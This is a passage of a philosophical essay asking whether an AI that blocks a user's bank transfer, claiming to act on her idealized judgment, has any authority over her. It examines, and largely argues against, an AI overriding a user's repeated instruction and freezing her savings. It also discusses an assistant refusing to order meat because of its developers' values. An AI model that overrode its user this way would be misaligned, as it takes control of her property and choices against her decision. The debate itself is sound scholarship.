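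Enoch thinks the doctors may give blood to the patient who would agree and to the unconscious patient who is anxious about needles. He is unsure about the other three. But he is confident that giving blood to a Christian Scientist is worse than giving it to a patient who is anxious about needles, whether the patients are awake or unconscious.

Several obvious explanations of the difference between the two unconscious patients fail. Both would refuse if they woke up. Both would consent if they were fully rational, if we suppose that rationality would rid one of his anxiety and the other of her religion. We can also suppose that the Christian Scientist would be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards, because her religion forbids her to accept blood but doesn't say that having received it is bad.

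Enoch explains the difference by how deep each person's motive is. The needle-anxious man feels stuck with his anxiety and would like to overcome it, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of how she thinks of herself. Enoch borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. She wants to refuse blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it, while he may want to be rid of the desire that makes him refuse. Overriding her therefore attacks who she is in a way that overriding him does not.

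This helps the AI's defender by showing that some desires have a better claim to be the person's own than others, but it also restricts the AI more than the defender may want. An AI that corrected every mistaken belief might predict that the Christian Scientist's idealized self would have no religion and would welcome the blood. On Enoch's account, acting on that prediction would be an assault on her, because her actual commitment calls for respect even if it is irrational. The procedure may filter out desires she feels alienated from, but it may not replace the commitments she lives by with more accurate ones. A procedure limited in this way follows something nearer to Ben-Moshe's true self than to his ideal self.

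### The salt at dinner

Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner because she is concerned for his health. He appreciates the thought, but sometimes he insists. He tells her that he understands the health issues, but it is his body and his life, and he wants the salt. If she still won't pass it, she offends against his autonomy, at least in some such cases. Yet her refusal threatens neither his deep commitments nor his ability to write his own life story.

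Enoch concludes that people care about autonomy in two ways: they want to live by their own deep commitments (nonalienation), and they want the final say over certain matters, whatever they choose (sovereignty). Hypothetical consent can sometimes address the concern for nonalienation, because treating someone as she would agree to be treated if her superficial desires were out of the way can be a means of respecting her commitments. It cannot address the concern for sovereignty, because if the decision about the salt is his and he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is "neither here nor there".

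The distinction also explains why people disagree about the value of hypothetical consent. With unconscious patients, they are mostly thinking of nonalienation. With sex, they care above all about sovereignty, and the fact that a person would have agreed cannot cancel an actual refusal. Enoch thinks that politics is close to the case of sex. A government that acts in perfect accord with everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship if the people it governs have no say. He would count the accord in its favour, but he considers hypothetical consent "hopeless" as an account of legitimate political authority.

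Enoch leaves open how the two concerns are related. Perhaps sovereignty matters only because people who have the final say usually end up living by their own commitments. If so, a machine that followed Ana's commitments more faithfully than she does would serve the purpose of sovereignty better than her own choices. The salt case counts against this view of sovereignty, since the daughter does wrong without affecting any deep commitment. But the AI's defender could reply that she breaks a rule that protects deep commitments in general, and Enoch has no argument that rules this out. So the objection to the AI is more secure if having the final say matters in itself.

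### Ana on the trek and Ana at home

Enoch thinks sovereignty is not relevant to unconscious patients in the way it is to conscious ones. Ana's situation on the trek is similar, although she will be back. Nonalienation still matters. If the AI leaves her savings alone because she has long been determined never again to live without a reserve, it respects one of her commitments.

Estlund takes a similar view of such cases in *Normative Consent and Authority*. He imagines a man in a coma for whom one treatment would cost the fingers of his left hand and end his career as a saxophonist, while the alternative would leave him unable to sing. He suggests that the doctors should ask what the man has come close enough to choosing, given the beliefs and desires he would actually have brought to the decision, rather than which treatment is better for him. Estlund offers this tentatively, but it gives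 the AI's defender some support from the person who asks what makes you boss. That support extends only to views Ana would actually bring to her decision, which include her views about her brother and her reserve but not those she would hold after years of study.

The AI must also consider whether she would want it to decide at all. In an example Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it while he was away. Ana might likewise have agreed to invest if someone had reached her, and still be furious to come home and find 200,000 gone. Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to ask what an ideal adviser would recommend for the person as she is, rather than what she would choose under ideal conditions.

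At home, Ana has read the AI's reasoning and ordered the transfer, so sovereignty is at stake. Her deep commitments may still favor the AI's block, and she may even be disloyal to what she cares about most. That supports a claim about nonalienation, but it does not make the block her decision.

Enoch admits that sovereignty may sometimes need a little idealization. If a composer seems to have made a mistake in her score, correcting it may respect her sovereignty and not only her deeper commitments. But if she insists that it's not a mistake, we cannot plausibly claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. We can try to persuade her, and we might even change the score for the sake of commitments she is betraying. Similarly, if Ana types the wrong account number, the AI can correct it. But once she has heard the AI's case and repeated the order, overriding her cannot plausibly count as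 respecting her sovereignty.

This doesn't prove that blocking her would be wrong all things considered. Enoch thinks it may be permissible to give blood to the conscious patient who is anxious about needles, and he notes that consent can make an act less seriously wrong without making it right. Hypothetical consent might do the same, so perhaps blocking Ana is less bad than blocking a customer whose idealized self would also have invested. But the block is harder to justify than the transfusion, because it saves money rather than a life. Even when an override is excusable, it gives no one authority, just as a doctor who may treat a struggling patient against his will does not gain the power to give him orders.

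### Why a better Ana has no better title

Estlund's question can also be asked about Ana alone. The following argument is an inference from Estlund's and Enoch's views, but neither makes it in these works. Enoch comes closest when he dismisses what he would have decided about the salt.

An ordinary adult's right to run her own life doesn't depend on how well she runs it. If it did, a neighbour who was better with money than Ana would have some claim to manage Ana's savings, and Ana's right would grow and shrink as her judgment improved or declined. Children, and adults who cannot manage at all, raise a separate question.

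Estlund says that advantages like the idealized Ana's do not make anyone boss. If the right to run Ana's life does not depend on being good at it, a version of Ana who is better at it has no more right to run it than Ana does.

The defender's reply that the expert/boss fallacy concerns two people, while here there is only one, doesn't help much. If the idealized Ana is somebody else, the AI is carrying out the orders of a wiser stranger, and Estlund's objection applies in its usual form. If she is the same person, there is only one holder of the right, and the defender needs a reason why the judgment she would make should prevail over the one she has made. The defender can say that the idealized judgment is better informed and more carefully thought out, but that moves from "this judgment is better" to "this judgment should rule", as the epistocrat's argument does. Moreover, consent and refusal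 have their effects because somebody uses the power to give or withhold permission, and only the actual Ana has used it.

People do sometimes rank their own judgments, though. If Ana orders a transfer at two in the morning after a bottle of wine, most of us would want the bank to check with her at breakfast. But the sober Ana differs from the idealized one because she is an actual person who can cancel the order and will have to live with the result. We also don't always wait for better judgment. Ana would probably judge better after a holiday than at the end of a working week, and better at fifty than at thirty, but nobody thinks the bank should hold her instructions until she turns fifty. This suggests that a decision only has to be good enough to count as hers, and that a better one has no greater claim to be followed.

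A more serious reply is that the idealized judgment prevails because it is more truly hers, not because it is better. This appeals to nonalienation. Enoch describes a committed Christian Scientist who, facing a real risk of death, gives in to temptation and asks for a transfusion. Enoch finds it clear that the doctors should give it to him, although the request goes against his deepest commitment. He allows that this may be because survival is so valuable, so the example is not decisive. A case with lower stakes avoids this problem. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian, sober and well aware of her principles, orders steak. A waiter who brings her lentils instead may be loyal to her principles, but he has not respected her right to order her own dinner.

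The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that people should run their own lives only because they usually do it best. On that view, an AI that did it better would have a good claim to take over. But anyone who thinks this has already given up the second premise of the self-sourced argument, at least as a basic principle, because Ana would then have authority over her own life only as long as she ran it best.

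### Estlund's own hypothetical consent

The AI's defender has a better counterargument, drawn from Estlund himself. Few citizens have consented to their government, and he relies on normative consent to explain why democratic laws can bind them anyway. If laws can bind citizens through consent they never gave, perhaps the AI can bind Ana in the same way.

Estlund's *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) begins with the theory that nobody is under another's authority without consenting to it. The theory's supporters agree that some consent doesn't count, such as consent given under threat. Estlund points out that they set no such standards for refusal and let any refusal block authority. He asks why a refusal should still count when it is morally wrong.

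Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured says to a passenger, Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe would be wrong to refuse. But if authority always required consent, he could escape hers by refusing, and he would be free of it only because he had acted despicably. Estlund finds this implausible. He thinks Joe's refusal is null, so Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed.

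Estlund imagines that the attendant makes a modest mistake. She orders Joe to fetch bandages from the remains of an overhead compartment, and Joe correctly believes that it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages because she is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high. Since Joe's duty to follow her holds even when she makes some mistakes, it is a duty to obey her.

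Nobody has to ask Joe for his consent. Estlund argues that if Joe's refusal would have had no effect, a chance to refuse would have given him only a morally trivial choice. An AI that could rely on normative consent would not need to ask Ana either.

Enoch credits several writers with the line of thought behind the Transitivity Argument, including Gopal Sreenivasan in *Oh, But You Should Have*, a 2009 article on normative consent. In Joe's case, refusing is wrong because people are hurt and the attendant knows how to help them. Those facts might put Joe under a duty directly, without relying on consent that he ought to have given. Enoch thinks that normative consent is especially vulnerable to this objection because its hypothetical condition is already a moral one. Joe's case depends on what he ought to accept, whereas the unconscious patient's depends on what she would accept if she were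 awake.

Estlund replied to Sreenivasan in the same journal, and he returns to the general objection in *Normative Consent and Authority*. There he grants, for the sake of argument, that the attendant's authority rests partly on the facts about the crash. But he denies that this leaves the requirement to consent with no explanatory role, since something that has a ground can itself ground something else. He adds that calling Joe's refusal null is informative, because refusals so often do have an effect. This seems a sound answer to the charge that consent plays no part in the explanation, though Estlund leaves open whether the background facts are the more fundamental part.

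Hall's doctoral dissertation, *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* (2024), objects to the examples themselves. Hall argues that they show only an urgent task, which people have a duty to complete efficiently. That may require following someone's lead, but there is good reason not to consent to the leader's authority while doing so. He also argues that even if Joe has a duty to consent, this gives him reason to obey only the orders that bear on the task, whereas authority is supposed to make the fact that someone gave an order a reason to carry it out.

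Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, starts from a similar scene, in which someone takes charge of a group facing disaster. The others have to do as she says because she is telling them to do the right things, and Maring argues against the theories on which this makes her a genuine authority. Estlund uses the bandages example to answer this sort of objection, but it may not be enough. Arguing with the attendant could harm the injured more than her small mistake would, so Joe's duty to help them might by itself explain why he should fetch the bandages.

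*Consent & Its Cousins* (Edmundson 2011) raises a broader doubt, that consent theories, including Estlund's, have too few of the virtues of ordinary consent to justify a duty to obey the state.

### Would Ana do wrong in refusing?

Suppose that Estlund is right about Joe. Normative consent would still support the AI's authority over Ana only if it were morally wrong for her to refuse it, and it is hard to see why it would be. Joe's refusal leaves injured people without help that he could give, whereas Ana's puts her own money at risk to give her brother his chance. That may be foolish, but foolish choices are not generally wrong, and hers is fairly generous. The idealized Ana would decide against the restaurant, but that shows at most that investing is a mistake by Ana's own standards, not that it is wrong.

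A person's own aims can affect what she is morally required to accept. In Estlund's example, Jen has said that she will help Len clean the garage on some Saturday soon and do as he asks. If Len proposes tomorrow, she may be required to agree unless she has other significant plans. But Jen's aims matter here because she has already committed herself to Len. The AI's defender would need a similar commitment from Ana, such as permission given in advance, and the AI would then be relying on what she had done, not on what she would judge.

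Ana's refusal could be wrong if other people had a claim on the money. Suppose 60,000 of the 200,000 belongs to her sister, who left it with her for safekeeping. Ana would then be wrong to invest it, and probably wrong to resist an AI that tried to stop her. But the sister's claim fully explains this, without any appeal to Ana's idealized self or any prediction about her.

A defender who borrows normative consent must also give up the claim that the AI's authority comes from Ana. Hall observes that when consent theorists refuse to recognize someone's consent to slavery, they are still protecting that person's will, whereas Estlund's condition subordinates the will to morality. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund himself calls the nullity of wrongful refusals "anti-voluntarist", although he thinks a version that takes account of a person's actual motives may keep some connection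 to her will. On this basis, the AI would have authority over Ana because she was failing to do what morality requires, much as the flight attendant has authority over Joe.

Even a wrongful refusal would not entitle the AI to block the transfer. Estlund imagines that you have lent me your car several times and now want to borrow mine, which I am not using, to go to a film. I would be wrong to refuse, but you still may not take the car. A wrongful refusal of sex also keeps its full force. But if a roommate never lets you play the stereo, at some point you may ignore him. Estlund does not claim to know exactly which wrongful refusals are null, but he points out that when a refusal of authority is null, the only result is a duty to obey, and nobody gains permission to interfere with anyone's person or property.

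He later admits that this leaves him to explain why a wrongful refusal should still protect people from a gentle but unwanted touch when it cannot protect them from a duty to pay substantial taxes. Ana's savings are her property, like the car, and freezing them is interference. So even if she were wrong to order the transfer, the AI could still be wrong to stop it.

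## The reply that power passes to whoever works out what she would judge

Another objection applies even if the judgment of Ana's idealized self can prevail over her actual judgment. The idealized Ana does not exist, so she can't ring the bank, sign a form or correct someone who misreports her judgment. Before the AI can act on that judgment, someone has to choose an idealization procedure, run it on the evidence about Ana and announce the result. If those steps leave room for choice, the power that seemed to come from Ana belongs at least partly to whoever makes those choices.

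The objection doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes. Even a perfect predictor would need to know which Ana to predict.

### Berlin on coercion in the name of the real self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1959) distinguishes the question of how far other people interfere with me from the question of who or what controls me. The second question comes from the seemingly harmless wish to be one's own master. But people who think about mastering their own passions tend to divide themselves into a rational or far-sighted self that ought to rule and an impulsive self that needs discipline. Somebody else can then speak for the self that ought to rule.

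Berlin accepts that it is possible, and sometimes justifiable, to coerce people for the sake of a goal such as public health that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. The coercer claims to know their needs better than they do, which implies at most that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as he is. But the coercer may go further and say that they are already aiming at the goal, because a hidden rational will inside them wants it, whatever they say. Someone who believes this can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and oppress people on behalf of their real selves. Berlin objects that this confuses what a person "would choose if he were something he is not" with what the person actually chooses.

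The AI that blocks Ana's transfer could justify the block in two ways. It could tell her that it is stopping her for her own good. Berlin allows that this may occasionally be true, and that the interference may even leave a person with more liberty in the end. Or it could tell her that nobody is stopping her, because the judgment behind the block is her own. The self-sourced argument depends on this second justification, which Berlin rejects. If Ana objects to the block and tries to get round it, somebody is coercing her, however good the block is for her.

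Much of Berlin's case is historical. The real self came to mean a tribe, a church or a state that demanded obedience from its "members", and nothing like that happens when a bank's software models one customer. He also admits that the idea of non-interference can be abused in the same way, by protecting only the "real" man within. The AI's defender can add that the actual person could reach Ben-Moshe's ideal self by her own reasoning, whereas Berlin's victims may know little or nothing of the self that supposedly rules them.

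These are fair replies to the suggestion that Ana's AI leads toward tyranny. They don't answer Berlin's more general point that what people mean by freedom depends on what they take a person to be, so anyone who can redefine the person can make freedom mean whatever suits him. An idealization procedure contains a definition of the person. Whoever writes the procedure decides which of Ana's wishes count as really hers, and therefore whether blocking her counts as overruling her.

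### Why there is more than one idealized Ana

This would matter less if there were only one idealized Ana to find, because anyone who did the work properly would then get the same answer. But several philosophers who think a person's good depends on her idealized desires have come to doubt that a person has only one idealized self.

Better information sometimes narrows the possibilities, but it can also add to them. If Ana wrongly thinks the restaurant's landlord is reliable, correcting her belief may remove the restaurant from the list of things she wants. A person who has never tasted pineapple, though, may have no desire for it and then love it once she tries it. Similarly, if Ana knew about everything open to her, she might discover that she would love to run a restaurant herself, or to spend the 200,000 on training as a nurse. Several quite different lives might suit her equally well,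 and more knowledge would increase their number.

The order in which she learns things could matter too, even if she ends up with the same information. Suppose a simulated Ana spends a month with the letters her father's creditors sent, then a month in her brother's kitchen. She might see the restaurant as a way of falling into debt again. If she started in the kitchen, she might read the letters as the story of a family that stuck together.

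Information also doesn't settle a conflict between two things she cares about for their own sake. Ana wants a reserve and wants her brother to have his chance. With complete knowledge, she would know exactly what she would give up with each choice, but not how much each thing mattered to her. Two equally well-informed versions of Ana could weigh them differently without either making a mistake.

The AI's defender needs a way to choose between these selves without leaving the choice to the designer. The defender could use the procedure Ana herself prefers, but she may have no preference, or may have two that conflict, such as trusting her reasoning about money and her feelings about family. It is also unclear why her views on how to reflect should be exempt from correction when her other views are not. If her preferred way of reflecting led her to give up something she cherished, she might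 reasonably blame the method.

Another possibility is to use the procedure that Ana's idealized self would prefer, but finding that self already requires a procedure. If a procedure produces an Ana who approves of it, her approval doesn't do much to justify it, because a hypnotist who turned her into a miser could probably also make her grateful for the hypnosis.

A more attractive suggestion is to pick the idealized self that most resembles the actual Ana. This fits Ben-Moshe's insistence on modest idealization, and it would rule out many strange results. But resemblance is hard to measure. One version of Ana might keep more of her present values, another the two she holds most strongly, and a third those she has held longest. Some writers also find it odd to favor resemblance to the actual self when we idealize because that self is unreliable. That objection seems hasty, since Ana could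 be a poor judge of restaurants but a good judge of what matters to her.

One could also let all the idealized selves vote. But different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, so someone would have to choose the rule. An option might also win for conflicting reasons, none of which would mean much to Ana.

Perhaps the best suggestion is to show Ana her possible idealized selves, as far as anyone can, and let her decide which one to trust. The designer then has no say in the choice. But the final decision is Ana's again, and if she trusts an idealized self who would back her brother, the AI has no grounds to block the transfer.

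The problem is real, but it affects some questions more than others. It is hard to imagine a procedure on which Ana would want to burn the money or give it to a stranger who had already robbed her. Where all plausible procedures agree, it makes little difference who runs them, and the self-sourced argument avoids this objection. Where they disagree, the designer's choice of procedure matters, and close questions about what a person values are likely to be among the cases in which someone hears the AI's reasons and still isn't persuaded.

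### How the choice of procedure decides Ana's case

Whether Ana should invest in the restaurant is a question of this kind. Her expected loss from investing is 80,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that she has no extra dislike of risk and that the only other consideration is how much backing her brother is worth to her in money. By her own standards, she should invest if it is worth more than 80,000 and keep her savings if it is worth less.

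Suppose a developer is considering two idealization procedures. In one, a simulated Ana reflects calmly. She reads the figures, sleeps on them, and explains her thinking to a friend with no stake in the matter. In the other, a simulated Ana vividly imagines the alternatives, including the opening night, the day the restaurant closes, and years of family dinners with a brother she turned down. Both simulations have the same facts and the same starting values, and the AI predicts both without error.

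| Procedure | What backing her brother is worth | After the expected loss of 80,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm reflection | 50,000 | −30,000 | Keep the savings |
| Vivid imagining | 120,000 | +40,000 | Invest |

A sensible person could defend either procedure as an honest way of finding out what Ana really cares about. Yet a developer who chooses calm reflection has in effect blocked Ana's transfer, perhaps months before she opened her account and without considering cases like hers.

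A natural compromise would be to combine the two. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a rule that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend for people who are unsure which moral view is right. They give each view a weight, score each action by each view, and choose the action with the highest weighted total. The developer could treat idealization procedures in the same way. If vivid imagining has weight *w* and calm reflection has the rest, the value of backing her brother is

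50,000 × (1 − *w*) + 120,000 × *w* = 50,000 + 70,000 × *w*.

This exceeds 80,000 only if *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights the value is 85,000, and the AI allows the transfer. If vivid imagining has a weight of 40%, the value is 78,000, and the AI blocks the transfer. Under the compromise, the developer still makes the choice, but chooses a weight instead of one of the two procedures.

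If Ana has regretted most of her emotional decisions and few of her calm ones, that is some reason to favor calm reflection. But this treats later regret as the test of a good decision, and a person might regret a generous act only because it cost her money. It also helps to ask who benefits. A bank that profits from deposits would have an interest in calm reflection and could adopt it in good faith.

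The developer can reduce this power by letting the AI block a transfer only when every procedure on a published list yields a judgment against it. If calm reflection and vivid imagining are both on the list, Ana's transfer goes through. But if the restaurant had only a 5% chance of doubling her money, her expected loss would be 180,000, and both procedures would yield a judgment against investing. Someone still has to draw up the list, but adding a procedure can only make the AI less likely to interfere. This seems a considerable improvement, though it gives up much of the appeal of an AI that acts on better judgment.

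### Whether an accurate forecast could settle the choice

The examples may suggest that choosing a procedure is always a matter of taste or interest. Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) makes a related charge, which Sobel sets out and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to repair it. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's thinking if there is an independent fact about what is good for her. But philosophers who idealize often say that her idealized desires are what make something good for her, and Enoch thinks they then lose the natural reason for idealizing.

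He aims the dilemma at a family of theories about well-being, morality and reasons for action, but it also applies to Ana's AI. If her idealized judgment is only a guide to an independent fact about her good, the AI is relying on expertise again. If there is no independent fact, the developer needs another reason to prefer one idealizing procedure to another, and to prefer any of them to what Ana says.

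David Sobel, who defends idealizing, offers such a reason. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do all this double-blind. Each precaution is meant to give her an accurate idea of what each flavour is like, so the testers don't need a prior view about which one she ought to prefer. Idealizing desires has the same rationale. If I want something only because I have a false picture of it, then in a sense I don't want the thing itself.

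This is a good answer to the suspicion that every procedure is rigged, because it gives the developer a standard that can be stated without reference to the verdict. The standard also has some bearing on Ana's case. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the relevant desires were those of a person with a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual". A procedure in which Ana only reads figures would fall short of this. Vivid imagining would do better, provided that she imagined the empty bank account as vividly as the opening night.

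Even if Ana had a perfect forecast and knew exactly what both outcomes would be like, she would still have to weigh a 70% chance of one against a 30% chance of the other. If the simulation spends 70% of its time on the failed restaurant, she may end up cautious, and if it divides its time equally, she may end up hopeful. Sobel claims only that the ice cream test shows how a procedure can avoid being rigged, and he concedes that questions beyond simple matters of taste are much more contentious.

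His double-blind condition would be a sensible safeguard for a real system. If the developers had to fix the procedure before seeing any verdicts, the bank could not keep adjusting it to get customers to leave their money where it was. But the developers would still have power over the verdicts, just as an examiner who sets the pass mark before reading the papers acts fairly but still decides who passes.

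### When the fully informed self is a stranger

A longer or richer idealization might seem to leave the designer with less to decide, since the judgment of an Ana who had considered everything would depend less on which facts she considered first. Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes our idea of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all her possible lives at once. It would include her outlook as the woman who had chosen the religious life and as each of the women who had chosen various secular ones. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains that on such theories, to ask what is good for me is to ask what this "Ideal Advisor" would have me pursue.

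Rosati thinks such an adviser's verdicts would lack authority for the actual person. One reason is that becoming fully informed would change her, perhaps giving her different motives, and it is not obvious why she should care what the changed person wants. Another is that these theories identify a person with her present motives, though her ideals may conflict with them, so the theories cannot properly answer questions about what kind of person to be.

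Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. One of his arguments is that a person would need to experience all the first kisses she might have had in order to compare them. But after the first few she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anybody, so she couldn't know what the remaining ones would have been like for her. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader point that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", and compares it with familiar complaints about Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what imaginary people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Critics thought those people were too abstract and doubted that their decisions could bind real people.

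If Ana had lived through every version of the next thirty years, she would have gone bankrupt many times and usually recovered, so she might see losing 200,000 as minor. She would also have watched her brother succeed and fail in so many careers that she no longer much minded which one he had. The actual Ana cares a lot about both, partly because she will live only once and can't see how her life will turn out.

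*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a University of Manitoba thesis, disputes Rosati's conclusion. It argues that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motives, so a full-information theory can take account of what kind of person she wants to be. Sobel has also become more sympathetic to such theories. In his 2009 article he still thinks the first-kiss problem is serious, but he considers informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being available.

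Sobel also argues there that a desire need not be alien to me just because I don't have it yet. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because the resulting desires would be somebody else's. His argument is convincing about what is good for the visitor. But the locals only recommend a restaurant, and the visitor books the table. She would feel differently about a local who cancelled her booking and told her she would have preferred the place across the road.

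The designer therefore faces a trade-off. If the idealization is long, the idealized Ana's verdicts may mean little to the real Ana, and the AI would then be obeying a stranger the designer created. If it is short, she stays recognizable but keeps more of her present conflicts, and the designer has to decide how to settle them.

### Deciding which of her feelings are mistakes

Economists who want to help people choose better by their own standards face a similar problem, which lies behind Sugden's doubts about latent preferences. He and other critics say this approach assumes an inner rational agent, a coherent chooser inside each person whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology. If such an agent exists, economists can discover what it prefers by removing the distortions. Otherwise, the preferences they arrive at depend on what they have removed.

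Suppose Ana dreads losing her savings. An economist could treat the dread as loss aversion, the common tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and correct for it. The corrected Ana would be more willing to invest in her brother's business. The economist could instead treat her tenderness towards her brother as the distortion, because she would give nothing to a stranger with the same business plan. The corrected Ana would then keep her money. Psychology can explain how each feeling arose and how it affects her choices, but it cannot establish that one is a mistake and the other a value.

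Sometimes the classification is easy, as with a misread percentage or Luke's forgotten medication. The argument about the inner rational agent is therefore weak against corrections of fact or memory. It is much stronger when the AI accepts that Ana understands the investment but discounts one of her reasons for making it.

### Who does the imposing

Steingrüber and Baum argue that if an AI's built-in constraints coerce its users, the main coercer is the person or organization that defined the constraints, and the AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with a bank account. On this view, someone could be bossing Ana even though only a program stands in her way. This can fit Berlin's use of "coercion", which he reserves for deliberate interference by human beings.

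Steingrüber and Baum discuss value imposition, in which an AI subjects people to standards they don't share. For example, an assistant might refuse to order meat because its developers object to meat. They think the issue in such cases is usually coercion and less often authority. A self-driving car can keep to a speed limit without commanding its passenger to go more slowly. Similarly, Ana's AI can block the transfer without telling her that she has a duty to accept the block.

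An idealized-value AI reduces value imposition, but its developers' values still shape the account of what thinking something over involves. The developers could say that their assistant refuses to order meat only for users who would object to meat themselves if they thought about it. This improves on refusing everybody, because a user's own commitments now affect what she gets. But suppose the developers instruct a model to help people in ways those people would endorse on reflection. The instruction sounds neutral, but to follow it the model needs some standard for how long the reflection lasts, what facts it includes, and whether the person is calm. It will learn that standard from the examples and principles that its developers selected for its training.

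Collecting those examples from the public would not necessarily change this. According to Steingrüber and Baum, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that current proposals for democratic alignment all rely on undemocratic procedures, including training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum think this confuses the problem of how to get constraints into a system with the problem of who should choose them. The techniques are compatible with any view about who should choose, since either experts or the people the system affects could write the list of principles. If they are right, we have to find out who chose the content to know whose standard the AI is applying, even when we know which technique the developer used or the written principle refers to the user's own reflection.

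Steingrüber and Baum also argue that a person who can easily go elsewhere is not being coerced, any more than the customers of a vegan supermarket are. The assistant that refuses to order meat would coerce its user only if it were the standard way of shopping, by law or in practice, and so very hard to avoid. They conclude that competition between differently aligned AIs could remove much of the problem, even if experts set all the constraints.

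This works better for shopping than for savings. A supermarket that doesn't sell meat has no control over its customers' money. Ana's AI controls her savings, and to switch providers she has to move them out, which is the kind of transaction the AI can block. Her brother's deadline might also pass while she was changing banks. If she can make the payment herself at a branch that afternoon, then on Steingrüber and Baum's account she has probably been inconvenienced rather than coerced. The designer's power over her grows as that becomes harder to do.

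A deeper difference from Estlund is that Steingrüber and Baum trace the need for political justification to uncertainty. If we knew for certain which constraints were right, they write, we could justify imposing them. Because reasonable people disagree, we lack that assurance, and democratic approaches try to make up for it. Estlund would reject the starting point, since he denies that being right is enough to justify ruling anyone. So certainty about what Ana's idealized self would judge would supply the assurance Steingrüber and Baum say we lack, but it would not answer Estlund's question.

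The users could perhaps decide on the idealization procedure together. Steingrüber and Baum warn that any democratic process depends on assumptions that also need justifying, such as the equality of votes, and that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI effectively. Both warnings apply here. Even if the vote succeeded, Ana would be subject to a procedure that other people had chosen for her. That might be a respectable arrangement, and Estlund thinks democratic procedures can bind people, but the authority would no longer come from Ana alone.

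Their division of the work into steps suggests a smaller remedy. To reach a verdict, someone has to identify the relevant reasons, measure their strength, and combine them. The AI is well placed to find reasons Ana has overlooked and to do the arithmetic. In her case, almost all the designer's discretion lies in measuring what her brother's chance is worth. If the AI asked her for that figure and she said 120,000, the designer would have little left to decide. The AI would be carrying out Ana's own judgment about her brother, with the facts corrected, and the transfer would go through.

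### Translators, executors and trustees

Someone can interpret another person's wishes without being her boss. A translator makes choices in every sentence, and a bad translator can ruin a negotiation, yet we don't say that translators rule the people they speak for. The executor of a will may have to decide whether "my books" includes the sheet music. Anyone who objected to Ana's AI merely because it has to interpret her would have to object to translators and executors too.

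The comparison is strongest when Ana is on her trek. An AI that tries to work out her wishes must point to her history or values, which rules out much that a designer might like to do. Yudkowsky's argument for extrapolation over a programmer's list is persuasive for the same reason. A narrow procedure that corrected only plain errors of fact and otherwise relied on what Ana had said and done would leave about as little discretion as a careful executor has.

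Translators and executors differ from the AI in the refusal case. A speaker who hears that the translation is wrong can correct it on the spot, and a translator who insisted that the speaker would have meant something else on reflection would lose the job. The executor can't ask the dead person, but works from a document that person signed, and the heirs can go to court if they think the executor has misread it. When Ana reads the AI's reasoning and says that it has misjudged how much she cares about her brother, she is doing what the speaker does, but the AI treats her correction as one more thing the procedure should discount. No one else can make the correction, because the idealized Ana doesn't exist to confirm or deny the report.

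The defender's best comparison is with a trustee, who can sometimes refuse a beneficiary's request for money and may have wide discretion about what would serve her interests. We don't usually consider the trustee a usurper for this, even when the beneficiary is a competent adult and is furious. But the trustee's power comes from someone who owned the property, put it in trust, chose the trustee, and set the terms, rather than from the trustee's own view of the beneficiary's interests. A court can also remove a trustee who breaks those terms. Ana's savings were hers from the start, so only she could have made such an arrangement.

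## The view that her own prior permission is needed

Ana could set up something like a trust for herself. Suppose that in January she instructs the AI to hold any payment of more than 50,000 to a relative for three nights, even if she later asks it to hurry. In March, she orders the transfer to her brother, repeats the order after reading the AI's reasons, and has to wait until the third morning. This may annoy her, but the answer to "what makes you boss?" is now her own instruction in January, not how much the AI knows.

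On this view, authority can come from a person only if the actual person grants it and can take it back. The AI's prediction of Ana's idealized judgment, like the doctor's skill in Estlund's comparison, might give her a reason to grant the AI some authority over her money, but the AI has none until she does.

A person's power to give permission can conflict with her power to withdraw it, as when Ana tells the AI to ignore her for three nights. The familiar ways of giving someone else power over one's affairs differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

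### Four ways of giving permission

In ordinary delegation, Ana asks the AI to do a particular job, such as paying the rent. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), such a delegate claims no entitlement of its own, because the user is exercising hers through it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists what a valid authorization needs. The user should know which data the agent sees, how long its access lasts and which actions need separate confirmation. Permission for one task should not become a general licence to act in her account. She should also be able to withdraw permission without closing the account, and withdrawal should stop anything still pending, such as a queued payment.

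Delegation lets the AI do things for Ana, but it doesn't let the AI stop her from doing them. If the AI blocks a transfer she has ordered, it isn't carrying out any instruction of hers.

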